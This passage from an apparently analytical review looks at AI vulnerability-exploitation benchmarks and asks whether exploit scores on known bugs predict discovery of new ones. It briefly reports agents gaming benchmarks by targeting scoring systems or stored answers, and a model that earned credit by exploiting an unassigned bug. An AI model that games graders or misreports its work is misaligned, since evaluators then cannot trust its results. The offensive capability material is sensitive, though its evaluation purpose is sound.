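| Limit per attempt | Two hours | 300 turns |
| Attempts per bug | One | Three, with results combined |
| Scaffold | Mostly each company's own coding tool | The same one for every model |
| What counts | Reading a secret through the intended bug | Each of 16 capabilities |

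Several of these differences make it easier to score well on ExploitBench. It allows three attempts instead of one, and it supplies the patch, which shows exactly which lines were wrong. The choice of bugs probably matters too. ExploitGym includes V8 bugs that fuzzers found and that may have no exploit, whereas Lee and Brumley chose bugs that qualify for a Google bounty on working exploits. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so one score can't be converted into the other.

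Whether a benchmark limits time or turns also affects what it measures. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, the average number of requests to the model ranged from 54 for Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. A time limit favors fast models, but limiting turns instead doesn't account for speed at all, and speed could matter to someone attacking or defending a real system.

### Scores of newer models

Companies now usually report ExploitBench scores as the average percentage of capabilities that a model demonstrated, not the percentage of bugs it fully exploited. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of 16 capabilities (60%) in the version without reminders, where it ran its own code on 44% of the bugs.

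*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects results published by August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored about 70% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% with a two-hour limit and 35% with a six-hour limit.

In September, OpenAI announced its newest flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. A separate publication by noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

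The drop from 100% on older bugs to 39% on newly disclosed ones is a reason for caution about results on known bugs in general. Memory may explain part of the drop. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's caution that earlier exposure to the older bugs may have inflated the 100%, which combines five attempts per bug. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and recalled a different known one.

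That episode also suggests a weakness in grading without a judge. ExploitBench's checks for memory access and code execution run on the vulnerable version of V8 and measure what the exploit achieves, so an exploit of a different bug in that version could apparently earn the same credit.

Memory could explain the drop, but the newer bugs may also be harder to exploit, or V8's defences may have improved. Pu and colleagues found no clear drop on bugs fixed after their model's training data ended, but they tested crashes on a different program with an older model.

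Anthropic says in its safety document for Opus 5 that it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill at them probably comes from general improvement. If so, models should tend to get better at exploiting bugs and at finding them together, and exploit scores could help predict discovery. Two models of the same generation could still be good at different things.

### What a high score leaves unmeasured

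An agent can't find and exploit more bugs in a given set than it could exploit if they were pointed out to it, so a low score puts a useful upper limit on what it could do unaided. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of ExploitGym's 898 bugs, so even if it had found all of them itself, it could have been expected to exploit fewer than 2% within two hours. The limit becomes less informative as scores rise, and a score of 100% rules nothing out.

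Neither benchmark requires an agent to choose where to look or to recognise a flaw without a report. All nine models in ExploitBench ran the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, because the patch showed where to look. The agent also knows from the start that a flaw exists, so it never has to decide that code is sound, and it isn't penalised for a tendency to raise many false alarms.

Results for two Anthropic models suggest that it matters whether a model has to find the bug itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's safety document, thezvi describes Opus 5 as close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though it fell behind when runs lasted six hours. The gap was much wider on Anthropic's internal test without hints, where the models had to find the bug themselves. Mythos 5 achieved the top score on more than three times as many targets as Opus 5, although the counts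 are small and the tests use different programs.

Other tests remove only part of the help. In SCONE-bench, which Cheng and colleagues describe, the model has to find a flaw in a smart contract (a program that controls money on a blockchain) without a description of it, then exploit it in simulation. But the researchers chose contracts that somebody had already robbed, so the model didn't have to identify a vulnerable target. Mythos Preview was the only Anthropic model in the comparison to exploit all 12 contracts, with eight attempts at each.

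OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A perfect score on ExploitBench supports only the part about developing exploits.

A test by the security company Irregular comes closer to measuring the discovery of new vulnerabilities because it uses real software and hardware, with no planted bugs and no set route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. Some of these challenges allow the use of a known vulnerability, so the 39% doesn't measure discovery alone.

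## Audits of the benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be partly due to memory. If a model passes older tasks partly by remembering published answers, its score is a poor measure of its skill even at exploiting known bugs, and so is weak evidence of its ability to find new ones. Faults in the test software and agents that give up early can also distort a score, sometimes making a model look less capable than it is.

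### Bugs disclosed after the training data ended

Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for contamination by splitting its 1,507 bugs into those disclosed before a model's training data ended and those disclosed afterwards. The model can't have memorised reports of the later bugs. They did this for each of four models, which had descriptions of the bugs in both groups.

| Model | Older bugs reproduced | Newer bugs reproduced | p-value |
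|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model were equally good at both groups. None of the four gaps is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect. Three of the models did slightly better on the newer bugs, which is some evidence against a large effect for those models.

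The result for GPT-4.1 is less reassuring. It reproduced eight of the 142 newer bugs, but would have reproduced about 14 at its success rate on older ones. A standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about one percentage point higher on newer bugs to about seven points higher on older ones. If the true difference is about seven points, memory could account for most of the model's score on older bugs.

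The newer group is too small to settle whether memorisation raises the success rate. If memorisation raised it from 6% to 10%, the usual test would reach significance in only about three out of ten experiments with groups of this size.

Wang and colleagues also cite the low success rates of all the models they tested as evidence against memorisation. That argument does not apply to models that score above 80%. The comparison by date may not work for these models either. The newest bug in CyberGym became public on 21 April 2025, so a model trained on later data has no bugs from after its training cutoff to compare with the older ones.

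*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses in a system), made a similar comparison across 12 scenarios. It found that models did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities disclosed before their training data ended. However, the newer group also includes undisclosed flaws and flaws without a CVE entry, so the groups may differ in more than age.

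If a model has memorized reports of particular bugs, its score on known bugs overstates its ability to find new ones, because undiscovered bugs have no reports to memorize. General knowledge from old reports, such as how programmers tend to get length checks wrong, doesn't make the score misleading, because it also helps find new bugs.

### Right answers without an exploit

An agent can also get the right answer without exploiting the target. In capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, the agent must recover a hidden string called the flag, and most benchmarks check only whether the string is correct. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. Two AI judges looked for the first action that exploited the target and checked whether it came before the flag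 appeared.

Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit. Security researchers reviewed 92 of the results without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the results judged genuine and 86.7% of those judged undemonstrated.

Agents rarely recalled a flag from memory. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out the answer in 115 of these and remembered it in nine. In other cases the flag appeared in the target's output without an exploit before it. An agent might print the readable text in a program file and find the flag there. Milner and colleagues point out that the same command can be part of a legitimate analysis, so the line between a shortcut and a legitimate solution isn't always clear.

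Counting only flags backed by an observed attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, although a ranking of six models changes easily.

Milner and colleagues also cite CTFusion, a test in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of puzzles and 6.3% on puzzles from live competitions. The live puzzles may have been harder, but giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

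All these shortcuts make a score overstate an agent's ability to discover vulnerabilities. CyberGym and ExploitBench leave less room for them because an agent has to submit either an input that crashes a program or an exploit that has a measurable effect. Some agents have also targeted the scoring system or its stored answers instead of doing the task, which can inflate a score in the same way.

### Vulnerabilities with no public solution

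Researchers can largely avoid the memory problem by testing agents on unpublished flaws. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) does this in five software environments. Four contain flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth contains a variant of a protocol that they constructed for the study.

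Agents had three hours to attack or repair the software. In half of the conditions, they received a hint about the flaw's location in the source code in addition to the basic instructions. Grading programs with fixed rules, rather than AI judges, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Model | Agent software | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.600 |
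| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 0.533 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.133 |
| OpenAI's "Daybreak Blue" cyber-access service | Codex | 0.133 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 0.044 |

In a separate part of the study, three older models attacked 209 disclosed memory-safety bugs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 201 (96%), Claude Opus 4.7 on 167 (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex on 161 (77%). These figures are far higher than the scores on non-public flaws, but Heldt and colleagues warn that the comparison can't separate the effect of disclosure from differences in difficulty, scoring and choice of systems. The agents attacking disclosed bugs also received diagnostic output from a crash, a substantial advantage. The gap would be expected if known-bug scores overstate performance on new flaws, but it doesn't establish that they do.

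Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 70% on ExploitBench, but on this test Opus 5 scored more than four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that gap reflects ability, two models with about the same score on known bugs can differ greatly on flaws they have never seen.

Another possible explanation is that something about OpenAI's Codex software or OpenAI's service lowered the scores of the models run in Codex. Both entries that used Codex scored 0.133, and in a separate experiment GPT-6 Sol, also running in Codex, averaged 0.118 over 17 attacks. Heldt and colleagues found that five pairs of attack runs they inspected had different provider or configuration settings, and they don't know what effect this had. Each average in the table is also based on only nine or ten combinations of environment and instructions.

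The GPT-6 Sol experiment tested location hints in seven matched pairs of attacks. The hint raised the score in one pair, lowered it in two and made no difference in four. Seven pairs are too few to show that hints don't help, but finding the right code may not have been the main obstacle for these flaws. In CyberGym, by contrast, a description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate.

The researchers chose software they knew well and built each task around a flaw they already knew about, so the study tests exploitation without published answers more directly than it tests discovery. They caution that information about a flaw may have been in the training data even if no solution was public.

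### How the test software changes a score

Even when a model does the work without cheating, its score depends on the software that presents the questions and extracts the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, using ten models. These benchmarks test knowledge and analysis, such as rating a vulnerability's severity, and none requires an exploit.

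Berriche and colleagues identified 15 kinds of fault in how the benchmarks select questions, word prompts, run models, read answers and combine results. They checked each benchmark for each kind of fault and found 34 cases among the 120 combinations, with at least two in every benchmark.

Some flaws lowered a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. One benchmark stopped the model's output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it answered. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens, fewer than GPT-5.4's service would accept, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to match some correct answers. With a higher limit, it scored 81.4%.

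Faults can inflate scores too. On a task with 1,000 questions, Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the grading software could read. Both were correct, and because the benchmark left out unreadable answers, the model scored 100%. Its score would be 0.2% if all the questions were counted.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Some settings are matters of judgement, so the corrected orders aren't the only defensible ones.

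Exploit benchmarks avoid many of these faults because they run the agent's work instead of searching its text for an answer, but problems with how the agent runs can still affect the scores. In CyberGym, o4-mini often asked the user for confirmation and then ended its attempt because there was no user to reply. Such failures make the score understate the agent's ability at both exploitation and discovery, since a user who replied might get much better results.

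### One ability or several

Berriche and colleagues also report that most of the 23 tasks rank models along one main dimension. They used principal component analysis, which first finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a table of scores. That pattern accounted for 95.25% of the variation, and they interpret it as a general difference between stronger and weaker models.

The figure may not support that reading. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers rescaled each model's scores across tasks before the analysis. This gives every model the same average, which removes differences in overall strength. The remaining variation mostly reflects how hard each task is, which is largely similar across models. For example, with consistent settings, all ten models scored at least 85% on one benchmark of general security knowledge, and all scored below 9% on one task that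 involved extracting attack techniques from reports.

The audit's other results also fit poorly with a single scale of model strength. Two tasks in which models rate severity had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. This correlation is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tasks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Ten models form 45 pairs, so about 29 pairs were in the same order and about 16 were in opposite orders. Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different scoring rules.

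Other studies provide better evidence for a general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' benchmark scores, and that no other component was larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, and built an index that assumes a single underlying ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each model with one number and predicts its benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that real models have particular strengths.

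Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, much smaller component besides general capability, though it is only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on this component are good at multi-step agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. Searching for bugs is a multi-step agent task, so two models with the same general ability might still differ in how well they do it.

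If general ability drives most scores, exploitation and discovery will be correlated even if they have no particular skill in common. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. They will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, with no contribution from any shared security skill. The standard way to remove this effect is the partial correlation

r(E,D | G) = (r(E,D) − r(E,G) · r(D,G)) / √((1 − r(E,G)²)(1 − r(D,G)²))

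where E is the exploit score, D is discovery, G is general ability and r is the correlation between two of them. If the observed correlation between exploitation and discovery is 0.81, the partial correlation is zero. If it is 0.90, the partial correlation is about 0.47, which would be evidence of something more specific in common.

A correlation that comes entirely from general ability can still be useful for prediction, though a mathematics score might predict discoveries as well as an exploit score does. The prediction is likely to fail for a model trained heavily on one kind of task. Wang and colleagues tested three models specialised for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported programming problems. Despite strong results there, none reproduced more than 2.0% of CyberGym's bugs. A model trained specifically to write exploits could likewise do poorly at discovery, and its exploit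 score would then overstate how many new bugs it can find.

### Agents that stop early

Low scores can also come from agents that give up when they could still make progress. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with up to 2,000 turns per attempt. Under the benchmark's original rule, an attempt ends when the model replies without using a tool, for example with a message that further progress is impossible. This rule ended 96.7% of DeepSeek's attempts and 92.7% of MiMo's before the turn limit.

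Kang and colleagues then ran a version of the test in which they told the model to continue whenever it stopped, and had it summarise its work when the record grew too long. The average number of capabilities demonstrated, out of 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Most of the progress came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, by which point 42% of its turns were attempts to stop.

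DeepSeek achieved a capability in 10.6% of the cases where it had earlier declared that it could not, and MiMo did so in 13.7%. Runs without such a declaration achieved the same capabilities about twice as often. The declarations may have led the models to try less, or the models may have made them mostly in runs that were already going badly.

To test the first explanation, Kang and colleagues changed the summaries to record these judgements as unproven. They also restarted the model from a summary whenever it tried to stop too often. They tested these changes on the 21 bugs for which Mythos Preview had run its own code, and measured the average share of capabilities demonstrated in at least one of three attempts.

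| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original stopping rule | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Told to continue, with summaries | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Also with restarts and "unproven" labels | 51.8% | 67.0% |

With the last method, MiMo ran its own code on five of the 21 bugs, up from none under the original rule. Its 67.0% exceeds the 58.6% that GPT-5.5 achieved on the same bugs, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how long each was allowed to work. The extra effort raised DeepSeek's average cost per attempt from $0.21 to $2.82. The results cover only two models and one program, V8.

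When a model stops early, its benchmark score understates what it could exploit if someone kept it working. Early stopping may have less effect on discovery. Kang and colleagues' main comparison used bugs that another model had already exploited, so a model that called the whole task impossible was always wrong. In an open search, most code has no serious flaw, so an agent that gives up on a file will often be right. Telling it to continue on every file would cost far more per bug found.

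*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, rose with spending, but much more for some models than for others. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work.

The scaffold can affect results as much as the budget does. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) gave the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ten vulnerability-discovery tasks with several scaffolds. The model completed all ten with OpenCode for a total of $8.58, five with EnIGMA for $21.06, and five with Cybench's own agent for $49.34. The paper suggests that the two weaker scaffolds discard useful parts of the record when it gets too long, though it didn't test this separately. A known-bug score obtained with either could understate what the model would find with OpenCode, but ten tasks are too few to say by how much.

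## Models tested on both known and unknown bugs

The most direct way to measure transfer is to run the same models on known bugs and on current software, then compare the results. Few researchers have done this, and none with more than a handful of models. Others accidentally found new bugs while testing agents on known ones.

### CyberGym's open search

After measuring how well models reproduced known bugs, Wang and colleagues ran two of the models on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which contained 1,748 programs that accept a fuzzer's inputs. Both models used the same scaffold, got only the source code, and had to produce inputs that exposed a vulnerability. The researchers confirmed the new vulnerabilities by hand.

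| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs reproduced, with descriptions | 9.4% of 1,507 | 22.0% of 300 |
| Crashes in current software | 16 | 56 |
| New vulnerabilities | 7 | 22 |
| New vulnerabilities that the other model missed | 3 | 18 |

GPT-5 did better on both measures, so Wang and colleagues suggest that CyberGym is a "reliable proxy" for what agents can do in the real world.

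GPT-5's lead at discovery was probably not luck. Of the 21 bugs that only one of the two models found, GPT-5 found 18. If the models were equally good and each find were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 experiments.

This shows that GPT-5 is better at discovery than GPT-4.1, but it doesn't show that CyberGym scores predict discovery. With only two models, both measures would rank them in the same order half the time even if the measures were unrelated. With three models the chance would be one in six, and with five it would be one in 120. GPT-5 scored 2.3 times as high as GPT-4.1 and found 3.1 times as many new bugs, but two models are too few to show how fast discovery rises with the score, because a third might not fit the same trend.

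The agreement also depends on the reasoning setting, so a benchmark score can predict discovery only for the configuration tested. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reproduced fewer known bugs than GPT-4.1, but with high reasoning it did better than GPT-4.1 in the open search.

The conditions were close to ideal for transfer, since both tests used OSS-Fuzz projects, the same scaffold and the same measure of success, a crash. Even so, GPT-4.1 found new bugs much less often than known ones. Without descriptions of the bugs, it rediscovered 3.5% of those in the benchmark, but in current software it found one new bug for every 250 programs, or 0.4%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since many current programs may contain no bug that a fuzzer could reach.

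The two lists of new bugs also allow a capture–recapture estimate of how many such bugs there were:

7 × 22 / 4 = 38.5, or about 39

Together the models found 25 of an estimated 39 bugs, so about 14 would remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on just four shared bugs. With three shared bugs it would be 51, and with five it would be 31. The models probably also favoured the same easy bugs, which would make the estimate too low, so 39 is best read as a loose minimum. It covers only bugs that agents like these could trigger, not all bugs in the 431 projects.

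### New bugs found while working on old ones

Some agents found new bugs without being asked to. During the main CyberGym tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched version of a program, which the benchmark counts as failures. Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the programs' latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine zero-days, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. They also found 18 patches that hadn't fully fixed the original bug. Their introduction gives ten zero-days and 17 incomplete patches, perhaps because one of the incompletely patched bugs was still in the latest version and could count as either.

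The eleven models found only nine new bugs by accident in more than 16,000 attempts across 1,507 tasks, while GPT-5 found 22 in a single deliberate search of 1,748 programs. Agents working on an assigned bug sometimes find others, but a deliberate search finds far more for the amount of work. Because the nine are a total for all the models, they don't show whether models with higher scores made more of these accidental finds.

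#### Secrets captured through another bug

For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues counted all the secrets each model captured and those it captured through the assigned bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets, 120 of them through the assigned bug.

| Model | Secrets captured | Through the assigned bug | Through another bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
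| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.82, so models that were better at exploiting the assigned bug also tended to exploit more of the others. But GPT-5.4 exploited more than three times as many assigned bugs as Opus 4.6 and only half as many other bugs. The gap may be even wider than the table shows, because only the Claude judge, which is less accurate, assessed Opus 4.6.

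This is weaker evidence about discovery than it appears, because the other bugs may already have been known. ExploitGym uses old versions of programs, which often contain several flaws that have since been published, and a model may remember one of them. A model's persistence could also raise both counts. Opus 4.7, which often gave up early, ranks last in one column and second to last in the other.

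Wang and colleagues read the records to see how agents found the other bugs. Most often, an agent studying the assigned bug noticed a more useful flaw nearby, for example in similar code with weaker checks, so the assignment had already narrowed down where to look. More rarely, an agent decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and searched elsewhere, by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing the program. Only the second group chose where to look without that help, and the table doesn't separate the two groups.

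#### Browser engines and web applications

In other benchmarks, researchers confirmed that some of the bugs were new. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 344 known bugs in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. The agent gets the locations of the relevant source code, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect, but no description of the cause. It has 90 minutes to trigger the bug. This is harder than CyberGym's main version, though the agent still knows that there is a bug and roughly where it is. GPT-5.5 solved 58%, GPT-5.4 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 31%.

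Lee and colleagues run each input on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the patched one and the latest. A crash in the latest version may be a new bug. The tests found two zero-days in V8 and a SpiderMonkey bug that someone had already reported. One of the V8 bugs let an attacker escape the engine's sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. The two new vulnerabilities came from about 2,000 attempts, a rate similar to CyberGym's. Lee and colleagues credit them to the project as a whole, not to a particular model, so they can't be compared with the models' scores.

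Their results also show that a grading rule can hide the differences between models that a test of transfer needs. Lee and colleagues regraded the same answers with a rule like CyberGym's, which requires the patched version to run cleanly. On the V8 bugs, that rule credited GPT-5.5 with 18 successes, Opus 4.6 with 17 and GPT-5.4 with 16. Their own review of the evidence credited the models with 49, 23 and 36, respectively. The simple rule rejected many valid inputs, for instance because the patched version ended with a harmless error. Because of these grading errors, the rule's scores would seem to predict almost nothing about the models' discoveries.

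*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes both known and unpublished flaws in the same test. Its 15 web applications contain 110 vulnerabilities: 56 already public, 18 zero-days that the researchers reported to developers before using them, and 36 that the researchers planted. In the hardest version, the agent gets only the application's web address. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16% of the vulnerabilities per attempt on average, and 28% in at least one of three attempts.

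Comparing one model's success on the 56 public flaws with its success on the 18 unpublished ones would test transfer well, because the applications, agent and grading would be the same. But the overall scores combine all three kinds of flaw, and 18 is a small group. A model with a 28% success rate would be expected to find five of them.

Agents failed here mainly because they never reached the faulty page. Hints about which pages were vulnerable raised one system's success rate by almost 22 percentage points, while adding the type of flaw gave a smaller and less consistent improvement. GPT-5.5's success rate also fell from 35% for flaws two steps into an application to 11% for those six steps in. A test that starts at the faulty page wouldn't measure whether agents can reach it.

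While working on these tasks, GPT-5.5 also found a flaw that wasn't on the list. It allowed an attacker to write files outside the permitted folder in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image workflows. Liu and colleagues checked by hand that nobody had reported it. As in CyberGym, the discovery earned no credit.

#### One researcher's test of o3

A smaller test in 2025 led more directly to a new bug. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes Heelan's check of ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found several bugs there and used them as a quick benchmark for OpenAI's o3. He gave o3 code through its ordinary interface, without tools or a scaffold.

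According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found a known bug in the login code in eight of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in three runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. When o3 read about 12,000 lines of code covering all of ksmbd's commands, it reported a bug Heelan hadn't known about, in which the logoff code freed memory that another connection could still be using.

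This case is closer to real discovery than the accidental crashes, because the model had to recognise the flaw by reading the code. It also shows that a model can be useful despite a low score on a known bug. At a success rate of 8%, someone who can afford 100 runs and can check the answers will almost certainly see the bug at least once. The comparison between models is less informative, because chance could easily explain o3's lead of eight to three over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a single new bug can't show whether the models would rank in the same order on other bugs. Heelan also chose code in which he had already found bugs, so the model didn't have to work out which part of the kernel was worth reading.

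### OpenAI's totals for the Linux kernel

OpenAI has used agents running on successive models to find bugs in the Linux kernel, confirm them and write exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports 24 such exploits for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* dates to June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 in July. An unreleased model exploited 948 different vulnerabilities in October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). OpenAI announced that model in November as GPT-6 Cyber.

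The table compares the totals with scores on ExploitGym, which gives the model the bug. The 13% in the first row is the score of the general version of GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5-Cyber. The score for GPT-6 Cyber comes from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

| Model | Kernel total | Cost of the run | Cost per exploit | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | – | – | 13% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 | 25% in two hours, 35% in six |
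| GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 | 48.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in six, but the gaps between them are very different. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Cyber, the kernel total rose almost sixfold, while the ExploitGym score roughly doubled or rose by about 40%, depending on which time limit applied to the newer score. If discoveries had risen in proportion to the benchmark score, there would have been a few hundred exploits in October, not 948.

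Part of the increase comes from spending. At July's cost per exploit, October's budget would have paid for about 392 exploits, and probably fewer, since the easiest bugs come first. So 948 is at least 2.4 times what the larger budget alone would explain. But the new model can't take credit for all of the rest, because other things changed between the runs:

- The code was different. The October run searched that month's kernel, which had three months of new code and also fixes for bugs that people and other agents had reported since July.
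- GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised security model and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general one. OpenAI also has a GPT-5.6 Cyber, which would make a closer comparison and which scored 32.1% on ExploitGym.
- Dollars measure what customers pay, not how much work a model does. If the price per token fell, the cost per exploit would fall even if the agents did exactly the same things.
- Counting rules matter at this scale. In October, agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI reduced to 948 by grouping those that used the same flaw. A total that skipped this step would be 23% higher.

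In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the assigned one, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check. The 20 are clearer examples of discovery than ExploitGym's unintended successes, because the bugs were unknown. They made up 10% of the claimed exploits, while unintended successes made up 43% of GPT-5.5's captures on ExploitGym. The difference fits the suspicion that many of the unassigned bugs exploited in ExploitGym were easy or already public flaws in old software.

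The totals come from OpenAI, which sells the models and didn't rerun the older ones on October's kernel. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with the same code, budget and checks would separate the model's contribution from everything else. At July's price, that would cost about as much as the October run.

### Finding bugs without being able to exploit them

In all the comparisons so far, the models that did better on known bugs also tended to find more new ones. In Firefox, however, Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities but could rarely turn them into working exploits. It showed the same weakness on ExploitGym, where it exploited only two of the 185 bugs in V8, Chrome's equivalent of Firefox's JavaScript engine.

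Exploit scores would therefore have badly underestimated Opus 4.6's ability to find bugs. A model with a low exploit score can still find many bugs and report them to developers without exploiting them. Opus 4.6's 67% score on CyberGym was a better indicator in this case.

The next model, Mythos Preview, closed most of that gap. It exploited 38 of the V8 bugs on ExploitGym, and 17 of those exploits still worked with mitigations on. Anthropic also describes an exploit in which the model combined four web browser vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Any relation between finding and exploiting measured on Opus 4.6 would therefore have been out of date one model later.

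A bug that an earlier model found but couldn't exploit isn't safe to leave unpatched, because a later model can start from that finding and only has to develop the exploit.

Opus 4.7 is a second example of a model with results on both kinds of test. On ExploitGym, it exploited seven bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, about 17 times as many. In *AgentCyberRange*, where the agent had to find the flaw itself, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 29 of the 110 vulnerabilities in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31. GPT-5.5 led on both tests, but its large lead on ExploitGym nearly disappeared on *AgentCyberRange*.

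This is probably because Opus 4.7's tendency to stop early lowered its ExploitGym score and because the kinds of bug differ. Exploiting a memory error takes careful work with the program's memory, whereas many web flaws can be exploited by finding the right page and sending the right request. The skill ExploitGym measures is therefore a small part of the work on web applications, so being bad at it does little to lower a model's results there.

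### A stand-in task and live discovery

The comparison with the most models comes from a benchmark that contains no known vulnerabilities. For *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) fuzzed open-source C and C++ programs and noted when an input took a branch that no earlier input had taken. They then gave agents the source code and the branch's location and asked for an input that would take that branch. The benchmark has 60 of these tasks in 16 programs. Agents attempt each task in two versions, one without feedback and one with a checker that reports how close an input came.

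This resembles a known-bug test in that the agent knows the location and has to build an input that reaches it, which is much the same work as triggering a bug from a description. Memorization is less of a problem because nobody has published the answers.

Shi and colleagues also ran five models on current software. Each model had 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, so the easy parts of the code were already covered. The models had to reach new code and look for bugs, and the researchers confirmed the reported bugs by hand. Bugs of any kind counted, including wrong results and hangs, so not all of them are vulnerabilities.

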